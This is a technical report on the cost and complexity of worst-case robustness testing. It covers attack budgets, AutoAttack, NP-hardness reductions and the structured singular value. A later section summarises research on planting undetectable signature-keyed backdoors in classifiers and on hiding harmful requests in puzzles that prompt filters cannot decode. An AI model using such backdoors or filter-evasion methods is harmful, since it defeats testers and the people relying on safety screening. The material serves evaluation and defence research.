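# The computational cost of worst-case robustness evaluation for controllers and learned models

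## What a worst-case test computes and how its cost is counted

Worst-case robustness evaluation tests a system under the most harmful conditions that a stated set of rules allows. Engineers apply it to two kinds of system, classifiers and controllers. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. A controller works in a feedback loop. It takes in a measurement, issues a command, and then takes in the next measurement, which depends on how the controlled system responded. Examples include an autopilot that holds a drone at a set height and a policy learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning). A classifier may fail on a photograph after changes too small for a person to notice, and an autopilot may fail under a series of gusts even if none of them is strong. Finding the worst case usually takes far more computation than running the system.

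The rules make up the threat model, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. The adversary chooses the input or disturbance to make the tested system do badly, and in an evaluation it is nearly always a search algorithm. For images, the usual limit on its capabilities is a perturbation size ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm, an ε of 8/255 means that no colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by more than 8. For the drone, the limit might be a top wind speed at every instant. A white-box adversary has the system's parameters and gradients, while a black-box adversary sees only outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box testing because a system that withstands an adversary with full knowledge also withstands a less informed one, but not vice versa.

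### A maximum inside a mean

Let f be a classifier, x an input, y its correct label, and L a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. Ordinary testing estimates

average-case loss = mean over (x, y) of L(f(x), y).

Worst-case testing lets the adversary add a perturbation δ to each input first:

mean over (x, y) of [ max over allowed δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ].

The bracket is the worst-case loss at one input, the highest loss that any choice within the threat model can cause. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this expression standard for neural networks. It also applies to control, where x is a starting state, δ is a sequence of disturbances, and L is the total loss over the run, such as the drone's total deviation from its set height. If the wind is specified by 100 values a second, the adversary chooses 1,000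 numbers for a ten-second run.

Random sampling estimates the mean quickly, often from a few hundred or a few thousand inputs, however many pixels each one has. But it cannot reliably find the maximum. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials of that system would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Exhaustive search is also infeasible. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values, and testing every combination of just the lowest and highest allowed values would take 2^3072 images, a number with 925 digits.

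An evaluator must solve the inner maximum again for each input and each retrained model, because a perturbation that causes an error on one photograph may do nothing to the next, and retraining changes the loss that the adversary maximizes. The best search method also varies. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) assembled 576 attacks from interchangeable parts, ran them on seven datasets, and found that the strongest attack depended on the data, the model and the threat model. Testing a new defence may also require someone to study how it works and design an attack for it, known as an adaptive attack.

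Robust accuracy, the figure published in classifier benchmarks, is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. It is an average over inputs, so it can hide the ones that are easiest to attack. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, planted such inputs on purpose. They relabelled training images near a decision boundary as the runner-up class, trained a robust classifier on these and the ordinary images, and then searched for perturbations that restored the original label. With 1% of the training images relabelled, the search succeeded on 91.10% of the planted images that the model had learned, compared with an attack success rate of 36.82% on ordinary images. They chose the planted images for their fragility, so the 91.10% rate is not an estimate for natural photographs, but it shows how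 far a subgroup can differ from the average.

### Bounds from two sides

Evaluators rarely compute the inner maximum exactly. They bracket it. An attack is a procedure that searches for a harmful choice, and whatever loss it reaches, the true maximum is at least that high. A certificate is a proof that no allowed choice does more than a stated amount of harm, so the true maximum is at most that high. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write the relation as a chain:

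loss found by attack ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss allowed by certificate.

For accuracy, the bounds are reversed because higher values are better. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) uses this ordering to check its own certificates. Suppose that, out of 1,000 test images, the classifier gets 400 wrong, either before or under attack, and a certificate covers another 350. Robust accuracy then lies between 35% and 60%, and 250 images remain undecided. With more computation, a longer search may find successful attacks on some of the 250, and a tighter proof may certify others.

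The gap is hard to measure in practice because doing so requires the exact answer. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) compared a pool of seven attacks with exact answers on small networks. The pool overestimated the distance to the nearest misclassified input by only 2.04% to 4.65% on average. For larger models, attacks are usually compared with other attacks. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) compares each set of attacks with the best result that any attack in a large pool achieves, and shows that larger query budgets bring a well-chosen set closer to that result. The pool's best result may itself fall short of the true worst case.

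Carlini and colleagues point out that a typical certificate covers only the particular inputs in the test set.

### Why a failed attack is ambiguous

One run of the model is enough to confirm a harmful input found by an attack, but an attack that finds nothing may mean either that the system is robust or that the search was weak. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) calls the difference between the true worst-case loss and the loss that a given adversary finds the model's "obscurity" to that adversary. The paper re-tested published defences with a search that estimates gradients from pairs of ordinary model runs. PixelDefend, which cleans up an image before classification, fell from 75% accuracy in its original evaluation to below 10%. Another defence, which removes noise from the image, fell from 75% to 0%. A network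 hardened by adversarial training (training on attacked images) stayed close to its original 47%, so the defence with the lowest original accuracy of the three had the highest under the new search.

One common cause is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless to the attacker without removing the harmful inputs. Carlini and colleagues observe that attacks also very often fail because of correctable errors in how they were applied. They advise doubling the number of search steps to see whether the success rate rises, and also running attacks that use no gradients. Each check adds at least as much computation as the original test. Repeating the search many times still leaves some doubt. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, without outliers, but they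 conceded that isolated, much higher peaks could still exist.

### The price of an iterative attack

The workhorse among white-box attacks is projected gradient descent. It starts at a point inside the allowed region, often a random one. A forward pass runs the model and gives the loss; a backward pass computes the gradient, which tells how the loss would change with each input value. The attack moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back into the allowed region if it has strayed outside, and repeats. After a set number of steps it may restart from another point, and it keeps the worst input it has met. The cost is therefore

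inputs × restarts × steps × (forward pass + backward pass).

A backward pass takes about twice the arithmetic of a forward pass. An attack on 1,000 inputs with 5 restarts and 100 steps therefore takes 1,000 × 5 × 100 × (1 + 2), or 1.5 million forward-pass equivalents. Measuring ordinary accuracy on the same inputs takes 1,000. Running the attack separately at eight perturbation sizes raises the total to 12 million. These totals are upper bounds, since an evaluator can stop working on an input once an attack on it succeeds. Attacks succeed less often on robust models, so those models take the most computation to test.

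The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass because, in most layers, it performs two multiplications of the same size as the forward one. The first carries the gradient back to the previous layer, and the second works out how the weights should change. The research organisation Epoch AI puts the ratio of backward to forward computation between 1:1 and 3:1, with 2:1 typical of deep networks. An attack never changes the weights, so it can skip the second multiplication. Bu (2022), in *Accelerating Adversarial Perturbation by 50% with Semi-backward Propagation*, did this with one line of code, which cuts a step from 3 forward-pass equivalents to 2 and the worked example to 1 million. The theoretical speed-up is 1.5 times, and six attack libraries achieved 1.36 to 1.48 times on a standard image network. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment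 Studies* (2024) uses the lower count, with ten attack steps equal to about 20 forward passes.

Backpropagation computes the whole gradient with a fixed multiple of the compute needed to run the model once, however many input values there are. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026) traces the history of this result, and *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) reports that the multiple is always below 6 and typically between 2 and 3. Changing each input value slightly in turn and rerunning the model would instead take n + 1 runs for n values. For the 3,072 values of a small image, this method would raise the worked example from 1.5 million forward passes to about 1.5 billion. Some attacks also need a separate gradient for every class, so each step takes roughly as many backward passes as there are classes.

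Black-box attacks don't have access to gradients. They choose their queries more efficiently than by changing every input value in turn, but they still need many runs. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) cites a reference setting of 50 restarts with 20,000 queries each, a total query budget of one million. Controller testers often lack gradients too. If the simulator doesn't supply them, changing each of the drone's 1,000 wind values in turn takes 1,001 simulated flights for one step of the search.

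### Units of cost and what they hide

Classifier benchmarks mostly count queries, where each forward or backward pass is one query. The worked example uses 1,000 queries per input. AutoAttack, the fixed series of four attacks behind the public ranking RobustBench, uses up to 7,566, according to Scionis and colleagues. A query limit is easy to enforce. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) wraps the tested model in a counter that cuts off useful answers once an attack reaches its limit for an input, so that attacks written by different people are compared under the same limit. But a query count leaves out the differences in computation between small and large networks, and between forward and backward passes.

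Counting floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications, exposes differences in computation that a count of attempts hides. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) estimates a language model's forward pass at 2 × parameters × tokens. For a model of 8 billion parameters and a text of 200 tokens (word pieces), that is 3.2 trillion operations. One attempt by a gradient-based attack includes a gradient and forward passes for 128 candidate prompts, while one attempt by an attack that fills in a ready-made template needs a single answer from the target. A budget of ten attempts ignores this difference. Operation counts omit memory use, which is heavy in backpropagation, and do not measure how efficiently the hardware performs the operations.

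Wall-clock time captures all of that, and it is what the evaluator waits for. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) reports that time and the availability of accelerator chips often limit robustness testing. But hardware, software and batching can change the time by orders of magnitude for the same attack, so times from different laboratories are hardly comparable. Wall-clock time also doesn't measure an attack's strength. The paper's method predicts gradients instead of computing them, which raises the number of successful attacks per unit of time by 532% but lowers the success rate, leaving a looser bound on the worst case.

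In control, the natural unit is the rollout, one simulated run of the controller together with the system it controls. A rollout may simulate one second or an hour, and its model of the air may be crude or detailed, but a count of rollouts doesn't reflect these differences. The count also excludes the computation used to choose the disturbances, which took most of the run time in one laptop experiment.

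None of these counts include expert hours. Carlini and colleagues report that, in an analysis of defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference, the analysts spent five times longer re-implementing the defences than evaluating them. Designing an adaptive attack also takes human thought. A benchmark that runs the same attacks on every model avoids that work, but it is a somewhat weaker test.

### P, NP, coNP and NP-hard

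Operation counts describe one algorithm on one machine, while complexity theory studies how the work must grow with the size of the problem, whichever algorithm is used. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some algorithm answers in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. Computer scientists treat these questions as tractable. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check that quickly, even if finding the proof is slow. "Does an allowed perturbation change this classifier's answer?" is in NP because a computer can check a proposed perturbation with one forward pass. coNP is the class for which every "no" has a quickly checkable proof. "Is the classifier robust at this input?" is in coNP because one harmful perturbation proves the "no", though a "yes" need not have a comparably short proof.

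A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for everything in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP. Marro and Lombardi prove that attacking a common type of neural network is NP-hard in general. This result concerns the hardest cases, and a particular network may be much easier to attack or certify.

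## Why finding the exact worst case is hard

The networks in Marro and Lombardi's hardness proof are ReLU networks. Each node multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds them up with a constant to get a total z. It then outputs ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which is z if z is positive and zero otherwise. A node is active when z is positive and inactive when it outputs zero.

Finding the worst input would be easy if the evaluator knew which nodes are active there. Once the pattern of active nodes is fixed, the network computes a linear function. Under the ℓ∞ norm the limits on the input are also linear, so the search is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. But k ReLU nodes allow up to 2^k patterns, so a network with 300 of them, tiny by current standards, allows up to about 10^90. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, attribute the difficulty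 to these patterns. If the number of ReLU nodes stays below a fixed limit, an exact search takes polynomial time however many inputs the network has. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, proves that an exact search also takes polynomial time for networks with only linear nodes.

### Turning a logic puzzle into an attack

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some allowed input makes a ReLU network produce a specified output. An NP-complete problem is both NP-hard and in NP. Their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange repaired, but its plan is sound and can be illustrated with a small example.

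The hardness proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes every clause true. Each clause joins three literals (variables or their negations) with "or". Every problem in NP translates into 3-SAT in polynomial time. So if 3-SAT also translates in polynomial time into an attack on a network, a fast exact attack would give a fast solution to every problem in NP.

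Take a formula with two clauses:

(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c).

Give the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and write "not a" as 1 − a. Each clause needs one ReLU node:

clause 1 = 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c))

clause 2 = 1 − ReLU(1 − ((1 − a) + (1 − b) + c))

The inner sum counts the true literals. If none are true, the ReLU node outputs 1 and the clause has value 0; otherwise, the node outputs 0 and the clause has value 1. A final node adds the clause values, so it outputs 2 exactly when both clauses are true. The input a = 1, b = 1, c = 0 makes clause 2 false, so the output is 1, while a = 1, b = 0, c = 0 gives 2.

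This works only for inputs of 0 and 1, and a network accepts any number. Set all three inputs to ½. Each clause then counts 1.5 true literals, and the output is 2. The same trick produces the top output for every 3-SAT formula, including formulas that no assignment satisfies. The network therefore needs an extra part for each input, to rule out the values in between:

bool(x) = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½.

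This expression is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and nowhere else. The adversary must find an input for which every bool(x) is 0 and the clause total equals the number of clauses. Such an input exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

The 2017 paper used a different expression here, ReLU(t − x) + ReLU(x + t − 1) for a small tolerance t, and accepted any result between 0 and t. Sälzer and Lange point out that every x from 0 to 1 passes that test. At x = ½, both terms are 0. An extended version of the 2017 paper fixed this flaw too, but left a gap in the argument that the problem belongs to NP. Checking a proposed input is fast only if the input has a reasonable number of digits, and the original proof set no limit on that number. Sälzer and Lange instead use the pattern of active nodes as the short proof. Linear programming then finds a matching input, and a standard theorem about linear programs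 guarantees that one with few digits exists.

They also fit everything into a network with one hidden layer and one output:

output = sum over variables of [ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½)] − sum over clauses of ReLU(1 − sum of literals).

With each input limited to the range from 0 to 1, a variable contributes at most ½, which it reaches only at the two ends of the range. Every failed clause lowers the output. For n variables, the maximum output is therefore n/2 (1.5 in the example) if and only if the formula has a solution. The allowed inputs form an ℓ∞ region of perturbation size ½ around the point where every input is ½, so finding the inner maximum of a worst-case test over this region would settle whether the formula has a solution. Gradients give little guidance in this search because each variable's term pushes its input towards whichever end is nearer, and the region has 2^n corners.

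The translation turns a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses into a network with only 600 ReLU nodes. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem remains hard even for networks whose weights and constants take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number.

Evaluating a classifier raises a narrower question, whether any allowed perturbation changes the label. Marro and Lombardi prove that this is also NP-complete. Their proof uses a network that evaluates a Boolean formula, treating each input above ½ as true and any other as false. Pairs of ReLU nodes make this conversion with a very steep step. The step can be steep enough because stored inputs have limited precision. For example, two different 8-bit colour values on a scale from 0 to 1 are at least 1/255 apart. The network outputs label 1 if the inputs satisfy the formula and label 0 otherwise, except that the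 starting point, where every input is ½, always gets label 0. An attack from that point can therefore succeed exactly when the formula has a solution. The result also covers other norms, including ℓ2, and attacks that aim for a particular wrong label.

### Certificates and robust training

Certifying an input means proving that no attack on it can succeed, so this problem is coNP-complete. Unless NP equals coNP, which few complexity theorists expect, some robust inputs have no short proof of robustness. Exact methods such as branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and rules them out one at a time, can then produce very long proofs.

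In robust training, the trainer picks the parameters before the adversary picks the input. The question is whether some choice of parameters keeps the label the same for every allowed input. Marro and Lombardi prove that this question is complete for Σ2P, the class of problems that NP-style guessing could solve with the help of an instant solver for NP problems. Complexity theorists generally expect Σ2P to be larger than NP. If it is, robust training would remain intractable in the worst case even for someone who could attack any network instantly.

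The proof divides a formula's variables between the trainer, who sets the parameters, and the attacker, who chooses the input. For example, suppose the formula is (a or b) and (a or not b), where a is a parameter and b is an input, and an attack succeeds if the formula is true. If the trainer picks a = 1, the attack succeeds with every input. If the trainer picks a = 0, then b = 0 makes the first clause false and b = 1 makes the second false, so the network is robust. Checking one choice of parameters is a coNP-complete problem, and there are 2^n choices for n such parameters.

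A network whose weights are all zero gives every input the same label, so it is perfectly robust. The training problem is therefore hard only if something restricts the trainer's choice of weights. In the proof, the trainer can set only certain parameters, each to 0 or 1. In practice, the restriction is that the classifier must also be accurate.

Marro and Lombardi suggest that this asymmetry helps explain why attackers keep breaking published defences. It may be part of the reason, but the proof concerns networks built from formulas, and re-tests by Uesato and colleagues suggest a simpler one, that the original evaluations used weak attacks.

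The asymmetry can also favour the defender. Marro and Lombardi describe a defence called Counter-Attack, which runs an exact attack on each incoming input and flags the input if the attack succeeds. If an adversary has changed an image's label by moving the image less than ε, the original image is within ε of the new one and has a different label, so the defence's attack succeeds. Running this defence is NP-hard, and fooling it with perturbations larger than ε is Σ2P-complete. Each query an evaluator made to test it would require a worst-case search.

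### The structured singular value

Control engineers ran into the same obstacle more than two decades before the 2017 paper. An engineer designing an autopilot knows the drone's mass and motor strength only within certain ranges. The structured singular value, written μ, measures how much combined uncertainty it takes to make the drone unstable. Let M be a matrix that describes how the drone and its autopilot respond together at one frequency, and let Δ be a matrix that holds the uncertain quantities in blocks along its diagonal. Feedback can lose its stability when det(I − MΔ) = 0. The definition is

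μ = 1 / (size of the smallest Δ for which det(I − MΔ) = 0),

with μ = 0 if no Δ satisfies the equation. For uncertain constants such as mass, the size of Δ is the largest deviation among them. Engineers usually scale the problem so that the allowed uncertainty has size 1. A μ of 0.5 then means that the uncertainty would have to be twice as large as allowed to cause instability, and a μ of 1 or more means that some allowed combination can cause it.

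μ is hard to compute because errors have to be checked in combination. Suppose there are two uncertain constants, δ₁ and δ₂, and M has zeros on its diagonal and off-diagonal entries 4 and 1. The determinant is then 1 − 4δ₁δ₂. If either constant keeps its nominal value (δ = 0), no error in the other can destabilize the system, so testing them one at a time would miss the problem. But if both are off by 0.5, the determinant is zero, so μ is 2.

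Braatz, Young and colleagues (1994), in *Computational Complexity of μ Calculation*, proved that deciding whether μ is at least k is NP-hard. They start from quadratic programming, which asks for the largest value of

|xᵀAx + pᵀx + c|

when each entry of x must lie between two given limits. The program is indefinite if its quadratic part curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, as the product δ₁δ₂ does. A search may then stop at a local peak far below the highest one, and deciding whether the maximum reaches k is NP-complete.

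Braatz and colleagues rewrite this program as a control problem. They replace each variable with the midpoint of its range plus δ times half the range, where δ is between −1 and 1, so the limits on x become limits on uncertainty. The objective becomes the gain of an artificial system, which is the factor by which the system multiplies its input. Because x appears on both sides of A, each δ appears twice in Δ. One more uncertain block feeds the system's output back into its input, and this loop can become unstable if the gain is high enough. With suitable scaling, μ is at least k exactly when the program's maximum is at least k. The new problem has fewer than four times as many parameters as the old one, so a fast way to compute μ would also solve indefinite quadratic programs quickly.

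The result holds when all the uncertain quantities are real numbers, like mass, and also when some are complex. Engineers use complex blocks for behaviour that their model leaves out, such as vibrations of the frame, and every physical system has some of it. Braatz and colleagues prove that including complex blocks doesn't remove the hardness, although these blocks seemed easier to handle numerically.

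### Approximate answers

An engineer might happily settle for a value of μ that is off by a factor of two. Fu (1997), in *The Real Structured Singular Value is Hardly Approximable*, rules out a general fast method for real uncertainties even at that standard. The proof begins with 3-SAT again and has the same two ingredients as the one for networks, now written as a polynomial:

sum over variables of x²(x − 1)² + sum over clauses of (1 − y)²(1 − y/2)²(1 − y/3)²,

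where y is the sum of the literals in a clause. Every term is a square, so the total is zero only if all the terms are. The first sum forces each variable to be 0 or 1, and the second forces each clause to have one, two or three true literals. Fu then constructs a matrix M for which det(I − ΔM) equals this polynomial, up to a constant factor. If the formula has a solution, some Δ makes the determinant zero. If it has none, μ is 0.

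Even testing whether μ is zero is NP-hard. If a fast algorithm always returned an upper bound of at most K times the true μ, it would return 0 exactly when μ is 0, because K times 0 is 0. It would therefore solve 3-SAT. This holds for every K, even one that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

In Fu's construction, the determinant can vanish only where every variable is 0 or 1, and the case where all are 0 is excluded. The smallest destabilizing Δ, if one exists, therefore has size 1. So μ is either 0, when no parameter error can destabilize the system, or 1, when the system fails at the edge of the allowed range. An algorithm that always came within 0.4 of the true μ could tell these cases apart and would also solve 3-SAT, so the argument doesn't rest only on the fact that any multiple of zero is zero.

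μ is easier to approximate when the uncertainties are purely complex. Computing it exactly is still NP-hard, but Fu cites a polynomial-time upper bound that exceeds the true value by at most a factor proportional to the size of the problem. The bounds engineers compute in practice are often much closer to the true value than such guarantees require.

Marro and Lombardi's construction similarly shows that it is hard to estimate a classifier's smallest harmful perturbation to within any fixed factor. If the formula has no solution, their network gives label 0 to every input, so no perturbation can change the label. If the formula has a solution, a perturbation of size ½ is enough to change it. A fast algorithm for estimating the smallest harmful perturbation to within any fixed factor could therefore determine whether the formula has a solution. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness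 for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest harmful perturbation in the ℓ1 norm to within a factor of 0.99 × ln n, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, that factor is about 9.

### Hard cases that someone can build on purpose

A proof of NP-hardness doesn't identify a case on which a given evaluator will fail. Cryptography comes closer, because it provides methods for generating problems that, under stated assumptions, nobody can solve efficiently without a secret key.

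A digital signature is a short code that the holder of a secret key attaches to a message. Anyone can check the code, but nobody else can feasibly forge it. Marro and Lombardi describe work by Garg, Jha and colleagues (2020) in which a classifier requires a valid signature with its input, so that an attacker limited to polynomial time can't fool it. Harmful inputs may still exist, because somebody could in principle guess a valid signature, but an attack using any realistic amount of computation would find none of them. The accuracy under attack would then be far above the true robust accuracy, and doubling the number of search steps would not reveal the gap.

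In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) show how a dishonest trainer could use this tool. The trainer delivers a classifier that behaves normally but contains a hidden check for a signature. With the key, the trainer can alter any input slightly so that it carries a valid signature and gets whatever label the trainer wants. A tester who can only run the model can't feasibly find an input on which it differs from an honestly trained one. For one training method, they prove that even a tester who reads all the weights can't tell the difference. This result assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve.

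Goldwasser and colleagues' method can produce a classifier that nobody can efficiently distinguish from a robust one, even though every input has a harmful perturbation. A valid certification method must reject that classifier. If the certification method is efficient, it must almost always reject the robust version too, because otherwise it would distinguish the two and contradict their theorem. This result concerns a trainer who cheats. It gives no reason to think that ordinary training produces such models by accident, and an evaluator who trains the model independently avoids the problem.

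In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study filters that inspect a prompt before a language model receives it. Under cryptographic assumptions, they construct models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Roughly, an attacker hides the harmful request in a puzzle that the model has enough computing time to solve but the filter doesn't. An evaluator who screens prompts with a system that uses much less computation than the tested model may therefore miss harmful requests that the model can understand. The theorem proves that such models exist, but it doesn't show that any deployed model is one of them.

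### Where the assumptions stand in December 2026

Nearly all of these results depend on P ≠ NP or on a cryptographic assumption, and AI systems have recently been settling old questions in this area quickly. P ≠ NP was still unproved in late November. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) put its probability at 96%. He had lowered his estimate from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then raised it to 96% after both companies proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP.

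The Exponential Time Hypothesis, now refuted, was that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. Without it, NP-hardness is no longer evidence that a problem needs exponential time, which affects how older papers should be read. Fu, for example, concluded that any algorithm with good approximations of real μ should be expected to take exponential time, and that no longer follows. The refutation may make little practical difference. A running time of 2^(n / log₂ n) would be enough to refute the hypothesis, yet for 10,000 variables it comes to about 2^753 steps. A faster 3-SAT algorithm would also help an attacker only if translating the network into a formula didn't add too many variables.

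Other recent results have made approximation look harder. Aaronson (2026) reported in *Shtetl-Optimized* that OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture in October. As a result, doing even slightly better than a standard polynomial-time method is now known to be NP-hard for many optimization problems. One of them is Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. An early proof that μ is hard to approximate used Max-Cut.

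If P turned out to equal NP, an exact evaluator that runs in polynomial time would exist in theory, but polynomial time can still mean n^100 steps. A proof therefore might not supply an algorithm that is fast enough to be useful in practice. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) makes this point about codebreaking.

The cryptographic assumptions are less settled. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected schemes, but said these do not include the post-quantum standards from the US standards agency NIST, which are designed to resist quantum computers. The designer of a signature-based backdoor can replace a broken signature scheme with a sound one. Backdoors that hide from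 a tester with full access to the weights depend on the assumption that lattice problems are hard. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, describes a theoretical quantum attack, found with unreleased Claude models, that slightly weakens the mathematics behind two encryption standards. Anthropic says the attack poses no real-world risk, and it does not overturn the lattice assumption.

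### Easy cases and practical sizes

Exact evaluation is easy in many useful special cases. Braatz and colleagues note that when the matrix M has rank one (all its rows are multiples of a single row), the computation needed to find μ grows more slowly than the size of the problem. Marro and Lombardi cite a polynomial-time method for classifiers that decide by the sign of a quadratic polynomial. The method always either proves that the classifier is robust at an input or finds a harmful perturbation. But a quadratic polynomial is a much simpler model than an image network, and the restrictions that make exact evaluation easy tend to exclude the systems people most want to test.

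The difficulty also depends on the problem's size, and an exact calculation may be manageable for a drone with six uncertain constants. Braatz and colleagues thought it futile to pursue exact methods for general problems beyond small sizes, but they expected a combination of approximation, local search and branch and bound to work on typical problems.

Marro and Lombardi's experiment gives a rough idea of how large a neural network can be before finding the exact worst case becomes impractical. They tried to find the exact distance to the nearest misclassified input for about 2,300 images from each of two standard datasets. For each dataset they used nine networks, with between roughly 2,000 and 80,000 parameters. The whole process, including attacks and test runs, took about 45,000 core-hours on a computing cluster, or around one core-hour per image for each network. The solver still failed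 to establish the exact distance in 12% of cases on one dataset and 16% on the other. The same attacks with faster settings took about eight hours on a single desktop computer, but they can't guarantee that their answers are optimal.

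## What gradient attacks on classifiers cost and how close they come

Exact search is impractical for networks with tens of thousands of parameters, and competitive image classifiers have tens of millions. For these classifiers, evaluators rely on gradient attacks, which increase the loss in small steps but are not guaranteed to find its maximum.

### Projected gradient descent, step by step

Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More?*, write one step of projected gradient descent under the ℓ∞ norm as

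new image = P(old image + α × sign(gradient of the loss)).

The gradient has one entry per colour value. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attack keeps only the sign of each entry, so every value moves up or down by the full step size α. This norm limits each value separately, so moving one value less wouldn't allow another to move more. The ℓ2 norm limits the overall length of the change, so the attack rescales the whole gradient to length α, and the values with the most influence on the loss move furthest.

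P projects the result back into the allowed region. Suppose a colour value starts at 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, with ε at 8 and α at 2. If its gradient stays positive, it moves to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The next step would take it to 110, and the projection puts it back at 108. A value that starts at 250 stops at 255, the top of the scale.

Restarting from another random point can escape a local peak, but it takes as much computation as the original run and often gains little. Melis and colleagues tested attacks with and without random starting points on three models trained to be robust, and the success rate typically changed by 0.1 percentage points or less.

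The step size is harder to get right. Large steps overshoot a peak in the loss, and small ones may not reach it before the iterations run out. Auto-PGD (APGD), the version of PGD used in AutoAttack, starts with large steps and halves them when the loss stops improving.

The choice of loss can also make an attack fail. Most attacks use cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The model computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits. Take four classes with logits 5, 3, 1 and 0, where the first is correct. The correct class gets a probability of 0.86, and the gradient is informative. Now multiply all logits by 100. The model still picks the same label for every image, but the probability is now so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1. The loss and its gradient become zero, and the attack has nothing to follow. A second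 loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), avoids this:

DLR = −(correct logit − target logit) / (largest logit − average of the third and fourth largest).

The target is the wrong label the attack is meant to produce. With the second class as the target, the DLR is −2/4.5, or about −0.44, both before and after the multiplication, so the gradient does not vanish.

### AutoAttack's four stages

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). They combined four attacks because each of them may fail badly on some classifiers, while at least one worked well on every classifier they tried. Different attacks also tend to succeed on different images. The standard version, according to a copy of its documentation on the software index Ecosyste.ms, runs these stages:

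1. APGD with cross-entropy, without restarts.
2. APGD with DLR, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn.
3. FAB, which looks for the nearest point where the label changes, again for nine wrong labels.
4. Square, which uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image, keeps the changes that help, and stops after 5,000 forward passes.

Only images that survive one stage go on to the next. Melis and colleagues counted the forward and backward passes on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For a large network trained to be robust, with ε at 8/255, they found:

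| Stage | Average passes added per image | Total so far | Success rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 196 | 196 | 28.6% |
| APGD, DLR | 1,244 | 1,440 | 32.2% |
| FAB | 1,850 | 3,290 | 32.2% |
| Square | 3,393 | 6,683 | 32.2% |

FAB and Square took nearly four fifths of the passes and didn't raise the success rate. They added almost nothing on two other robustly trained models either. But on a fourth model, whose defence masks its gradients, Square raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%. An evaluator who knew in advance that a model didn't mask its gradients could skip the last two stages, but the test is run partly to find that out.

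The maximum of 7,566 queries per input reported by Scionis and colleagues is an average over images. Of the 90 combinations of model and norm, the one that needed the most queries was a model that kept 77.1% robust accuracy under the ℓ2 norm. Attacking 10,000 test images at that rate takes 75.7 million passes. At the other extreme, a model that misclassified every image under attack needed 183 passes per image, or 1.8 million in total.

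Across the results, the average number of passes per image rises almost linearly with robust accuracy, which implies about 9,700 passes for an image that survives all four stages. Without early stopping, each model would therefore take about 97 million passes. Early stopping saves 98% of these passes for the weakest model but only 22% for the one that needs the most passes.

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* that, on a single Nvidia V100 chip, AutoAttack takes about 115 hours to evaluate the top model in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking and 177 hours to evaluate the runner-up. The runner-up needs slightly fewer passes, but each one takes longer.

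### Attacks that return a distance

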